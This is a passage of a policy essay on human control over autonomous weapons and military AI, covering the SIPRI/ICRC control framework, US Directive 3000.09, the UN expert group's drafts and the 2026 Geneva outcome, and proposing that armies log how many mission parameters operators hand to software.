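One advantage of limits over attention is that they leave a record. An army can't easily tell whether its operators look at the screen less than they did last year, but it can look up every abort distance they have set. Devitt's signed directives would help further, because a named person would have to agree to each loosening. Devitt also warns against decisions becoming box-ticking, and a commander who renews the same directive every week may soon be doing that. The record is useful only if someone has the job of comparing this year's limits with last year's and the authority to restore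 the old ones.

### Three kinds of control and one American directive

Official rules have increasingly adopted the idea of setting limits in advance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in 2020 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), described three kinds of control. An armed force can restrict the weapon's targets, where it operates and for how long. It can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out of a zone. It can also have people supervise the weapon and intervene.

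The five claims mostly concern supervision. The defenders of command rely mainly on restricting the weapon and choosing its surroundings, which still work after the radio link is lost. But SIPRI and the ICRC recommended combining both with supervision, since each of the three has weaknesses. A zone with no civilians on Monday may have some by Wednesday, and someone has to notice the change.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also combines them. Besides the limits on time and area, the 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", as Wood quotes it. They must also give clear feedback on their status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The update the president ordered in June 2026 may change these requirements.

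The directive covers weapons, so its safeguards do not apply to software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. Critics such as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues consider this a serious gap.

The gap looks even stranger if Wood is right. In the invented strike, the system would normally need the senior review for autonomous weapons if the planner launched the drones by itself, but not if the operator first had to press a button to approve the target. The rules treat the button as an increase in human control, but it may add very little if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

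### What the declarations say about automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It applies to military AI generally, including software that only gives advice, but it is not legally binding. It says states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

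Training is worth having, but it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. A government could meet the declaration's standard by giving its operators a lecture that makes them no better at noticing what the software leaves out.

A United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 on a more detailed text. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), contains much of what the defenders of command would want. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, which would rule out initiative like the ground vehicle's if a weapon used it to change a significant limit. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a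 way for it to deactivate or destroy itself.

The draft also tells states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", without saying how. The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so this instruction applies only to the people who configure, launch or supervise them. An analyst who approves a list of recommended targets is much more directly exposed to automation bias, but the draft does not cover the system that analyst uses.

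In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states for tighter limits on targets. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC said earlier drafts had contained this restriction. The use of other objects can change, so a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time the weapon strikes. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could attack the guns on the east bank but not the warehouse, which is a military objective only because of what is stored there. That would protect the displaced families better than any of the four limits in the table, but only weapons whose targets people select could attack the ammunition.

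Human Rights Watch had a different objection. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) pointed out that the draft told states to ensure human judgement and control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lacked it. By September, the organization was urging states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control", so that nobody could read "control" as control by a machine.

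### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have left open how much control people can exercise before launch. During the talks, the group's chair asked whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could include control exercised before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye's delegate later said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Hepworth and colleagues could accept that reading, as could Wood.

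Delegations disputed the wording almost to the end. On 3 September 2026 the chair presented a revised draft and sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The chair had dropped one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Switzerland called the result the minimum basis for moving forward. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026).

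The report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers objected. The conference instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draw up an international instrument, with work to take place in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after that whether the text will be binding.

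The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because after more than ten years of talks, governments have a deadline for a text but no obligation to accept its limits.

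### Does anyone have to review the next delegation?

None of these documents specifically requires a review when people hand more mission parameters to software, though two come close. The GGE on LAWS draft says states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects they expect it to have. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. It also calls for another senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets are substantial enough.

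Both provisions apply mainly to changes in the weapon or its intended use, but delegation can grow without either kind of change. Patriot crews, for example, could hand over the decision to fire by flipping a switch that had been there from the start. A review of the upgrades would have been a chance to ask about the switch, but the switch itself was not a modification.

The same could happen with a planner that can already choose all eight parameters when the army buys it. At first, operators might set the target, the hour and the acceptable harm themselves. Two years later they might set only the objective, even though the software has not changed since it passed its original review. The draft's rule against significant changes to mission parameters would not help, because it restricts what the weapon can change but does not require operators to keep setting the parameters themselves.

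To cover this, a rule would have to track how much people decide. The planner could log which parameters the operator set in each order, which ones it filled in itself, and which limits someone had loosened since the last review. An army could then require a new review whenever operators stopped setting a parameter in most of their orders, even if the software had not changed.
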